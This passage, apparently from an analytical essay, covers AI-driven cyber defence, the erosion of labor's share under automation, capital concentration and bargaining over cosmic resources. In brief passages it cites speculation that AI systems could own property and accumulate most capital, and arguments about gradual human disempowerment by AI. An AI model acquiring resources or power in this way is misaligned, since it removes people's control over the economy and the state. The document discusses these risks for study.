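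Finding flaws faster doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair them. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that AI searches can make an organization less secure if its staff can't sort and fix what the tools find. Critical infrastructure has a problem that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls "patch lag". Operators may be unable to interrupt a service to install an update, or the company that wrote the software may have closed. A browser such as Chrome, by contrast, receives frequent updates.

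Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. A national system could help organizations that lack their own specialists, but if it were faulty or compromised, it could affect many networks at once.

### Proofs that remove whole classes of flaws

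Defenders can sometimes use formal verification instead of finding flaws one at a time. This means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range. A computer can check each step of the proof. The method used to be too slow for most software. Specialists spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

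In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof can take defenders straight to the end of the curve, where attackers have no flaws of a certain kind left to find. A proof also falls on the favorable side of Jervis's distinction, because proving that a library is safe doesn't give its users a new weapon. Rival countries use many of the same open-source libraries, so they can all benefit.

The proofs leave out much of software security. Some show that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show that every program using the library is safe, and a correct program can't protect an organization that leaves its passwords exposed. Many of the attacks in the NCSC's report would probably have worked even if every line of code had been verified.

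### A shared weakness in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had been several years from switching their own systems to those standards, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

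Three days earlier, eight companies had endorsed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The signatories included direct competitors such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each benefits when its customers, suppliers and rivals adopt secure standards, because they all exchange data over the same internet. The companies can still compete for customers while treating the security of that network as a shared problem.

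The two separate discoveries are also evidence about how much different searches overlap. If two companies can find related weaknesses within months, a third developer might find them too. Defenders then have to act more urgently, but their searches are also more useful, because the weaknesses they find are more likely to be ones attackers would have found. One case can't show how common such overlap is, and the companies didn't say whether they had found exactly the same weaknesses.

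A weakness in a cryptographic method is much easier to remove before billions of devices use the method. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No production system was at risk, so people could reconsider HAWK before depending on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that this was an ideal time for AI to become good at testing cryptography because the world was still choosing replacements for its older methods.

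### Why biology may be harder to defend

A software company can copy a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine developer has to test the vaccine for safety, manufacture doses and reach people one at a time. Countries could share a vaccine's design freely, because knowledge is non-rival, and still compete for the first doses, which are rival goods.

Speed matters greatly when a disease is spreading. If the number of cases doubles every week and people don't change their behavior, there will be 4 times the original number when a response begins after 2 weeks, and more than 16,000 times the original number if it begins after 14. Better AI could reduce the time needed to design a treatment without reducing the time needed to run clinical trials or build factories by as much.

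A lead in AI may also provide less protection in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that many viruses still have no cure. These points are reasons for caution, but they don't measure the balance between attack and defense. Defenders don't always need a separate cure for each threat, because early detection, clean indoor air and protective equipment can work against many diseases at once.

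A contagious disease can also harm the people who release it, so most governments share an interest in prevention, as they do with loss of control of an AI system. That risk is less likely to deter groups that don't care about their own survival.

### Giving defenders a head start

If a new AI capability could help both attackers and defenders, its developer can offer it to defenders first. OpenAI took this approach in September 2026, initially limiting its Astra model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

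The vulnerability model shows how a head start could help defenders. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and attackers will find 50 of them. If defenders find and repair 50 over the same period, attackers can expect to have 25 usable flaws. If early access lets defenders find and repair 80 before the attackers begin, attackers can expect only 10. But if defenders repair only half of what they find, the head start reduces the expected number of usable flaws from 37.5 to 30.

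The head start may also be short, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. A company that withheld a capability from the public for a year would probably lose control over who had something similar well before the year ended. In August more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, so they had a commercial reason to issue the warning, but attacks did rise that autumn, which gives it some support.

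Deciding who counts as a defender is difficult. Large technology companies have the staff to use early access well, and repairing their products protects many people. Small hospitals and water companies may need more help but be unable to use a powerful tool safely. If developers choose only their best customers, early access could become a commercial advantage.

Foreign governments may suspect that early access is a head start for attack. If an American developer gives a model only to American companies and agencies, China can't easily check that they are using it to fix flaws. Publishing the fixes would reassure outsiders more than a promise would. It would also protect them, as long as they could install the fixes before attackers worked out the underlying flaws.

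### When to share and when to keep secrets

Treating a shared weakness as a rivalry can leave everyone less safe. Suppose a government discovers a flaw in software that both its own hospitals and a rival's ministries use. Keeping the flaw secret would let it gather intelligence worth 5, but if someone else found the flaw, its hospitals would suffer damage worth 20. The government should expect to gain from secrecy only if it thinks the chance of another discovery is below 25 percent. If the rival loses 5 from the spying, the two countries together gain nothing from secrecy but still bear the risk of an attack.

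Better AI tools could push that chance above the threshold, especially if developers keep finding the same flaws. A government that relied on old estimates of how often people rediscover flaws might therefore keep too many flaws secret.

The reverse mistake is to treat a hostile contest as a shared problem. A criminal gang gains nothing from helping its victims become secure, and its promises of restraint can't be relied on much. If a researcher publishes a working attack and 95 percent of a million vulnerable organizations install the fix within a week, 50,000 are still exposed. Giving every applicant early access on trust would create the same danger.

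Defenders can often share a solution without sharing the method of attack. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in December by urging everyone to adopt public standards while restricting access to their findings. The drawback of this secrecy is that foreign governments can't use the statement to check what the companies discovered, and they know that Washington learned of it first.

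## Who gets the gains from AI-driven growth

Even if AI caused no wars or disasters and made a country much richer, most of its people could end up poorer. People receive a country's income as wages, profits, interest and rent, and AI could change how much goes to each. Labor's share is the part that workers receive in pay and benefits. The rest goes mainly to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and land.

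### How much growth workers need

Total wages equal labor's share times output. If an economy produces 100 units and labor's share is 60 percent, workers earn 60. If AI then triples output to 300 while labor's share falls to 15 percent, workers earn 45, a quarter less than before, and the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 255.

Workers would have broken even with a 20 percent share, because 20 percent of 300 is 60. They gain only if output grows by a larger factor than their share falls by. Here output grew by a factor of 3, but their share fell by a factor of 4. If output had grown tenfold, they would have broken even with a 6 percent share.

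The worry that machinery could lower wages while raising total output is two centuries old. The economist Paul Krugman recounts how David Ricardo came to this conclusion after changing his mind about the Industrial Revolution. Economists still debate whether machinery had this effect in Ricardo's Britain, partly because the data are poor.

American workers have recently received a smaller share of a larger output. Labor's share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026). Given that decline, output per hour had to rise by about 21 percent to keep hourly pay from falling. It rose by much more, since even at 1.5 percent a year, the slow pace of 2007 to 2019, it would have grown by 47 percent over 26 years.

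The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows the same pattern over a shorter period. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation. Labor's share reached 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, employees received 49.6 percent of the country's income that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

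AI can't explain most of this decline. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that labor's share of income began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Changes in how statisticians classify income account for part of the fall. For the rest, Barr listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. Economist Gregory Daco said that the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

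### The lump-of-labor fallacy

Some forecasts of job loss subtract the hours of work that AI could do from the hours people work now. This assumes that the economy needs a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over is lost to people. Economists call this assumption the lump-of-labor fallacy.

Barr's *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), an earlier speech, gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over basic calculations and made accountants more productive without eliminating their profession. If a firm sells 100 financial forecasts a year and spreadsheets cut the accountant's time on each from 10 hours to 4, the same 100 forecasts take 400 hours of work instead of 1,000. But each forecast now costs less to produce, so the firm can lower its price and may sell more. The total work rises above the original 1,000 hours if the firm sells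 more than 250 forecasts. Selling 300 would take 1,200 hours, while selling 200 would take only 800.

Pointing out the fallacy therefore refutes forecasts that ignore new demand, but it doesn't prove that new demand will always be large enough or that people will do the new work. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh point out that a new job like writing prompts for AI combines small tasks that people already did, such as reading, evaluating and revising. If AI could do all of those tasks, it could do the new job as soon as the job existed.

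### What workers have experienced and expect

So far, AI has not caused economy-wide job losses in the United States. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out very large-scale displacement. Other researchers have found that younger workers have a harder time getting hired in some occupations, which an average for the whole workforce can hide. The 2026 results also can't show how later AI systems will affect jobs.

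There is also evidence that AI can help less skilled workers most. Barr describes an experiment in which professionals wrote short reports and analyses, then did similar assignments with AI. On average, they took 40 percent less time and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. But the experiment measured what workers produced, and an employer could respond to faster work by paying more, hiring more people or cutting staff.

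In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The average was 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports a different measure, the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, which rose from 5 percent in December 2024 to just over 10 percent a year later. About 60 percent expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry.

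The Boston Fed also found that the workers who felt AI had helped them most were relatively confident about their jobs. An estimated 14 percent of them were more likely to ask for a raise because of AI, compared with about 3 percent of workers who were neutral about its effect on their productivity. But this group made up only 6 percent of the sample, so it probably can't do much to raise labor's share of income.

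Few American workers expect workers to get most of the gains from AI. In June 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. According to the group's *AI at Work* (2026), 51 percent thought that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, 6 percent thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit. Among workers with a college degree, 46 percent expected AI to improve their own job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education.

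These answers are mostly about how the gains would be divided. A worker who expected AI to double output could still say that owners would get most of the benefit, so the 51 percent are not necessarily treating the economy as a fixed pie. The survey measures people's expectations, which could be wrong but are consistent with the recent fall in labor's share of income.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

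People could still find work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. The table shows what an AI system and a person can each do in an hour. The AI system here is a machine that someone owns, not a party that trades for itself.

| | Reports | Customer calls |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI system could write two reports in the time it takes to handle one call. If a person spends an hour handling two calls, the AI system saves 12 minutes and can write four more reports. Working alone, the person would have written only one report in that hour. The system's owner could therefore pay the person the equivalent of two reports, and both would be better off.

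This argument shows that trade can benefit both sides, but the wage may still be too low to live on. The owner won't pay more for two calls than it would cost to have the AI system take them. Since two calls take the AI system a fifth of an hour, the highest possible wage is a fifth of the cost of an hour of AI time.

| Cost of an hour of AI time | Highest hourly wage for a person |
|---|---|
| $200 | $40 |
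| $10 | $2 |
| $1 | $0.20 |

While chips are scarce, AI may stay expensive to run and wages may stay high. As companies build more chips and copy the software onto them, AI gets cheaper to run, and the maximum a person can earn falls too.

AI would also make some goods cheaper. When AI time costs $1 an hour, a report costs 5 cents, so a wage of 20 cents still buys four reports. The person becomes poorer only in goods that AI doesn't make cheaper. Food and housing need land and energy, and data centers and robot factories compete for both. If a day's food and shelter cost $20, nobody could live on 20 cents an hour, even though hiring people would save AI owners some money. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley asking why anyone would employ him if AI could do everything he does for less than it costs him to eat.

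### When automation raises or lowers wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy as a large number of small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and people do the rest. Because the economy needs all the tasks, the ones only people can do limit production, which keeps wages high.

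Automation moves workers into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers their pay. But it also encourages investment in machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, some workers have to compete directly with machines, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, using periods of 20 and 5 years from a 2023 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

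| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth reaches 18% a year sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
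| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain | Keeps growing as capital builds up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages rise at first in both the business-as-usual and baseline AGI scenarios, so the modest pay growth of 2026 is weak evidence about which one the economy is following.

Faster automation can also raise wages, up to a point. If some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's formulas and settings imply these long-run growth rates:

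| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% |

In the third row, wages double about every 12 years, but output grows so much faster that labor's share shrinks toward zero. (The paper gives the limit as one, but its growth rates imply zero.) Workers could therefore receive almost none of the output and still become much richer.

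The outlook for wages is worse if the economy also needs land, minerals or energy in fixed supply, because wages then fall after full automation as the number of machines grows. If the owners of these resources receive 5 percent of income, a tenfold increase in machines and labor combined lowers wages by about 11 percent. If they receive 30 percent, the same increase cuts wages in half. The owners get richer in both cases.

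AI can raise wages along with profits if it also speeds up invention. A society could keep wages growing, even if machines could do everything, by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh chose the numbers in their simulations for illustration, so the scenarios show what could cause wages to collapse but not how likely that is.

### If nearly all income came from capital

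A collapse in wages would matter less to people who owned capital, but *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that most people would own too little. It starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. In their account, when the rich bought more hammers, each extra hammer was less useful without more workers to use it, so returns on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality.

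If robots could do all the work, owners could add machines without needing more workers. Almost all income would then go to capital, and income would become about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Much of the poorest half's wealth is in their homes, which would gain little from automation.

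Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen even after the transition. Suppose two families each own $100,000 and earn 10 percent a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends half its income. After 50 years, the first has about $11.7 million and the second about $1.15 million. The second family is more than 11 times as rich as it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 9 percent. Without wages to narrow the gap, Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

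Poorer countries could also fall further behind. For decades many have caught up by importing machines and technology that made their plentiful labor more productive. If labor were no longer needed, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. He argues that it would reach 100 percent only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept growing forever. For capital to keep growing, investors must always earn enough to make saving worthwhile, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. If $100 of machines produces $30 a year and loses $10 in value, investors earn 20 percent. But rapid progress makes old machines obsolete, and if the machines lost $28 a year instead, investors would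 earn only 2 percent and would stop adding to them. Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent.

If labor's share fell from 60 to 30 percent, output would have to double for workers to break even, far less growth than they would need if the share fell close to zero. Albrecht's reply is most convincing about the period before full automation, when human work still limits what machines can produce. Trammell and Patel mainly describe the period after full automation, and they don't forecast when it will begin.

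Mowshowitz thinks both sides assume too much stability. If AI systems could own property and invest better than people, they might end up with most of the capital. Governments might also stop respecting property rights, especially if a few people claimed whole galaxies. He cares less about inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while others owned far more, as long as he could enjoy it in peace. But he agrees people have good reason to fear that wealth will become power.

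### Growing richer while losing leverage

Workers have influence partly because others need them. They can strike or quit, and governments that depend on their taxes have a reason to keep them educated and healthy. Influence over a government's decisions is closer to a fixed pie than income is, because one group can have more say only if others have less.

The table shows how workers could gain income and lose influence at the same time. The government taxes all income at 25 percent.

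| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 250 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 15 (60%) | 25 (10%) |

Workers earn two-thirds more, but the government now gets only a tenth of its revenue from them. But workers' share of income is an imperfect measure of their leverage. If machines couldn't run without a few thousand electrical engineers, those engineers could stop production even if they earned a tiny part of national income.

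The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the intelligence curse. They compare it with the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people. Jan Kulveit and other researchers describe a related danger, gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden seizure of power. Mowshowitz cites Kulveit's argument that if people lost both their capital and their ability to use force, they would also lose control of the state.

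Trammell and Patel discuss a historical version of this argument. Some scholars believe democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to workers who could organize easily. If so, democracy might weaken once owners no longer needed workers, and robotic armies could make revolts easier to suppress. But Trammell and Patel think societies could preserve democracy deliberately, just as people who wanted to stay fit had to start going to the gym when machines took over physical work. Oil also hasn't ruined every country that has it. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one.

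The Norwegian example suggests that a democracy may be able to keep sharing the gains if it arranges to do so while voters still have economic power. People who wait until they have lost that power would depend on the goodwill of whoever holds it.

### Remedies and what they assume about growth

Proposals for sharing the gains rest on different assumptions about how large those gains will be and who will receive them.

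| Remedy | Assumption about growth | Result if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A few companies will earn enormous profits | It pays out nothing |
| Tax on capital | Growth will stay strong despite the tax | The public gets a larger share of a much smaller total |
| Tax on natural resources | Output will grow so much that a small share is enough | Revenue can't replace lost wages |
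| Broad ownership of capital | Owners will receive much of the gain | People's shares add little to their wages |
| Slower automation | Protecting wages is worth the lost output | Workers give up growth that would have raised their pay |

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company promises a fifth of any annual profits above 1 percent of that, or $1 trillion. If it made $3 trillion in profit in a year, it would owe $400 billion. But ten companies that each made $900 billion, or $9 trillion in total, would owe nothing.

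Such a promise costs a company little today, because it will probably never have to pay. The promise might be hard to enforce against a company that had become richer than most governments. The company would also owe nothing under the clause if competition turned AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", a possibility Barr raised in November, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). In that case, much of the gain would reach customers through lower prices, and there would be less need for the clause.

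A tax on capital would work with any number of companies, but it would discourage saving, which would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does today. If a tax lowered annual growth from 18 to 15 percent, an economy that started at 100 would reach about 1,640 after 20 years instead of 2,740. People without capital would need 8.4 percent of the smaller total to have as much as 5 percent of the larger one, so a tax that gave them 15 percent would still help them a great deal. Albrecht warns that as long as workers matter to production, they bear part of the cost of the tax, because less investment means lower wages.

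Capital can also move to countries that tax it less. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors earned 5 percent a year and moved only their new investment, a low-tax country would have twice as much capital as a high-tax one in about a decade. If they earned 100 percent, it would take less than a year. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. This is why Trammell and Patel want countries to coordinate their taxes, though each country could attract investment by staying out of the agreement.

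A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move it abroad. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise. If output grew twentyfold, that 5 percent would equal everything the world produces today. Taxing all of it would raise enough to pay every person today's average income if the population didn't grow, but the gap between the richest owners and everyone else could still widen.

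Broad ownership depends less on how fast the economy grows, because a fixed share of capital income rises with the total. In the example at the start of this section, workers lost 15 units of wages while capital income rose to 255. If they had owned no capital before, they would need only about 6 percent of that income to make up the loss. Company shares can also carry votes, so ownership could preserve some of the influence workers would lose.

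Capital ownership is concentrated today. According to EconoTimes, the poorer half of American households holds about 2 percent of the country's wealth, and the next 40 percent hold 17 percent of publicly traded stocks. Trammell and Patel suggest giving capital to children who would inherit little, helping small investors pool their savings, and encouraging fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public sooner. They add that governments might have to limit how quickly people spend their capital, because someone who spent it all could no longer earn it back by working.

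## Whether vast but finite resources favor sharing

Taxes and broad ownership divide what an economy produces while it is still growing, but growth can't continue forever. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, cite an estimate that self-copying spacecraft could eventually reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. Because the universe is expanding, even a spacecraft traveling at almost the speed of light could never reach stars beyond a certain distance, which Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts at about 15 billion light-years. An economy that grew by 3 percent a year would become 10^20 times as large in less than 1,600 years, long before its spacecraft had reached most of the stars within that distance.

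Advanced AI could keep increasing the resources available to everyone for a long time and still leave a fixed total to divide in the end. That total could also be divided early, because whoever reaches a galaxy first may keep it for good.

### How much a share is worth

The case for sharing begins with diminishing returns. Suppose a party's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, with resources measured as a multiple of what it has today. Its utility today is 0, and each tenfold increase in resources adds 1. If the total available is 10^20 times what the party has today, having everything is worth 20 and having half is worth about 19.7, or 98.5 percent as much. A 50-50 gamble between getting everything and staying at today's level is worth only 10.

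Other preferences give different results. A party with satiable preferences might want nothing beyond a million times today's resources. A party with linear preferences values each extra unit as much as the last. The table compares the three kinds of preferences on a scale where having all resources is worth 100 percent and having today's level is worth zero.

| Outcome | Logarithmic | Satiable | Linear |
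|---|---|---|---|
| A sure half | 98.5% | 100% | 50% |
| A sure millionth | 70% | 100% | 0.0001% |
| An even gamble between everything and today's level | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows also show the chance of winning a party needs before it should fight for everything instead of accepting the share. With logarithmic preferences, it should turn down a sure half only if its chance of winning is above 98.5 percent. Diminishing returns therefore discourage war between well-matched rivals, but not an attack by a party that is 99 percent sure of victory. Even that party might accept the share if losing meant death instead of today's standard of living.

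A party with linear preferences values a sure half of the resources and an even gamble for all of them equally, so its only reason to prefer peace is to avoid the losses from fighting. If a war would destroy 10 percent of the total, the gamble is worth 45 percent. Two evenly matched parties with linear preferences would each accept any share above that, so they would have only the remaining 10 percent to bargain over. Two parties with logarithmic preferences would each accept as little as a ten-billionth of the total, because that would still make them 10 billion times as rich as they are today.

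A party this easy to satisfy could end up with very little, because a linear rival that knew its preferences could offer it slightly more than a ten-billionth of the resources and keep the rest. Peace would be likely, but the division would probably be unequal.

It isn't clear which preferences would matter most in a very rich world. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that as people get richer, they spend more on whatever has returns that diminish most slowly. That could be helping others, but it could also be collecting galaxies, making thousands of happy copies of oneself, or having more monuments than a rival. Growth could satisfy nearly all of today's wants and still leave people competing over those that can never be fully satisfied.

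Existing fortunes are only weak evidence that wealth makes people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. If their wealth earns 5 percent a year, they give away about 6 percent of their income.

These changing preferences are a reason to negotiate early. Someone who still lacks ordinary comforts might happily trade a claim to distant galaxies for them, but once they have every comfort, the galaxies may be all they still want.

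### How far a little generosity goes

Bostrom and colleagues propose that a very rich world should follow a principle called epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Under this principle, values that people could satisfy with a tiny fraction of all resources should receive that fraction, as long as almost nobody objects to them for reasons other than the resources they would use.

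They give the example of paying everyone in the world $40,000 a year. With a population of 7.6 billion, this would cost about $304 trillion a year, several times what the world produced in 2017. If annual output grew to about $6 quadrillion, about 5 percent of it would be enough. Similarly, if an extremely rich country could end poverty in the rest of the world with 0.1 percent of its output, giving 0.1 percent instead of nothing would matter much more than giving 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. They conclude that in such a world, preventing complete indifference is more important than raising the average level of altruism.

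How much a slightly generous ruler would share depends on what else the ruler wants. Suppose a ruler has logarithmic preferences and gives everyone else's logarithmic utility a millionth of the weight of their own. The ruler would spend about a millionth of all resources on other people. If total resources were 10^20 times today's level, other people would receive about 10^14 times today's level.

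A ruler who values each unit of their own resources equally would spend only up to a fixed amount on others, however large the total became. Each extra unit spent on others does less good than the last, so the ruler would stop once they valued keeping the next unit more. If the fixed amount were too small to feed everyone, further growth wouldn't help.

The principle also doesn't settle conflicts in which people object to the outcome itself. A government that wants a religion to disappear won't tolerate it merely because doing so would take only a small share of the government's resources.

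### Trade between value systems

People can also gain from their moral disagreements. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) compares this to two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world is better.

Much larger trades could be possible in space. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other galaxy. Each group would get almost everything it wants, even though the minority would have billions of times as many stars. Groups could also trade because they differ in which locations they prefer, how much they mind waiting, or how much risk they accept.

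Linear preferences leave less room for such bargains, since someone who has them would give up a galaxy only for something at least as good. The main exception is a use of resources that serves two values at once. Suppose one group values only happiness, another values only wisdom, and each controls half the resources. If they use their halves separately, each achieves 50 percent of what it wants. If they instead pool them to create beings who are both happy and wise, and each group considers this 80 percent as good as its own ideal, each achieves 80 percent. But a group that controlled 90 percent of the resources would do better alone, unless the other group could offer it something else.

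Similar values don't necessarily make compromise easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods. These two believers may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because they want to use the same resources for incompatible purposes.

### Competition that uses up the resource

The parties could also waste much of the total before they divide it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of space colonization in which nobody can enforce claims to unoccupied star systems, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonies grow, then spend their resources launching probes to found new colonies.

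Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 probes and 10 of them survive to found colonies. A more impatient colony could launch sooner, or send its probes farther at greater risk. Even if only 2 of its probes survived, its descendants would increase in number while pulling ahead of everyone else's. The same reasoning applies until, on average, 1 probe in 1,000 survives. Competition at the frontier then uses up everything that growth produces.

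If colonists' values vary and colonization lasts long enough, those who care most about speed will lead it, even if colonists aren't greedy at the start. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would likewise pass by resources that take a long time to exploit.

The outcome depends heavily on the lack of enforceable claims. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

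Sandberg doubts that racing would use up a large part of the universe. If probes can travel directly between galaxies, settlement takes few generations, so selection has less time to work. Extra fuel also adds less and less speed. With perfectly efficient engines, a civilization that turned half of its resources into energy and the rest into probes could launch the probes at 87 percent of the speed of light. Turning 90 percent into energy would raise that to 99.5 percent. Collisions with dust limit how fast probes can safely go, and the energy needed to reach that limit is small compared with the resources the probes could claim.

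But Sandberg doesn't think uncontrolled settlement would be safe. Fighting, or using resources too early, could still cause enormous losses. He cites an argument that a civilization could get up to 10^30 times as much value from the same resources by saving them for the far future. A party that expects a rival to seize its reserves has less reason to wait.

His model also implies that if two groups leave from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster probe to every destination and claim them all. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world could therefore take everything rather than a share proportional to its wealth. The poorer group's best hope would be to launch in secret, gamble on riskier probes or reach an agreement before the race began.

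### What an agreement would need

An agreement about distant galaxies would need a new form of enforcement. If one side broke its promise a million light-years away, the other wouldn't find out for a million years. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break. Sandberg warns that the parties must establish good rules before they lose contact. They might have to build the terms into the probes and inspect the probes before launch.

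Settlers might be able to defend a star system they already hold if they could destroy its resources before an invader captured them, since invasion would then be unprofitable. This would deter only rivals who want the resources, not someone who wants the settlers gone.

The power to destroy things also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gave her some of his resources. If he gave in, he would have less to spend on what he values, and if he refused, she might carry out the threat. Either way, he would be worse off than if he had never met her.

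Even rare threats could do great damage. Suppose people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does as much harm as 50 units spent on happiness do good. The other 99 percent would produce 99 units of good, but subtracting 50 units of harm would leave a net total of 49. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider preventing such threats worth a substantial sacrifice, though they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

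The starting point matters because each side compares a deal with what it could get by fighting. Suppose two parties value resources linearly, a war between them would destroy 10 percent of the total, and one has a 90 percent chance of winning the rest. Fighting would give them 81 and 9 percent on average. If they make peace and split the savings equally, they get 86 and 14 percent. Both gain from the deal, but the weaker side still gets a much smaller share because it would probably lose a war.

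Countries could get a more equal deal by negotiating before they know who will lead. Suppose each of ten countries has a 10 percent chance of ending up with everything and will otherwise stay at today's level. If the total is 10^20 times what each country has now and preferences are logarithmic (base 10), that gamble is worth 2 to each country, while an equal share is worth 19. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar case for insurance against losing the race. The case weakens as the likely winner becomes clearer, and countries whose preferences are linear in resources would gain only a lower risk of war from the insurance.

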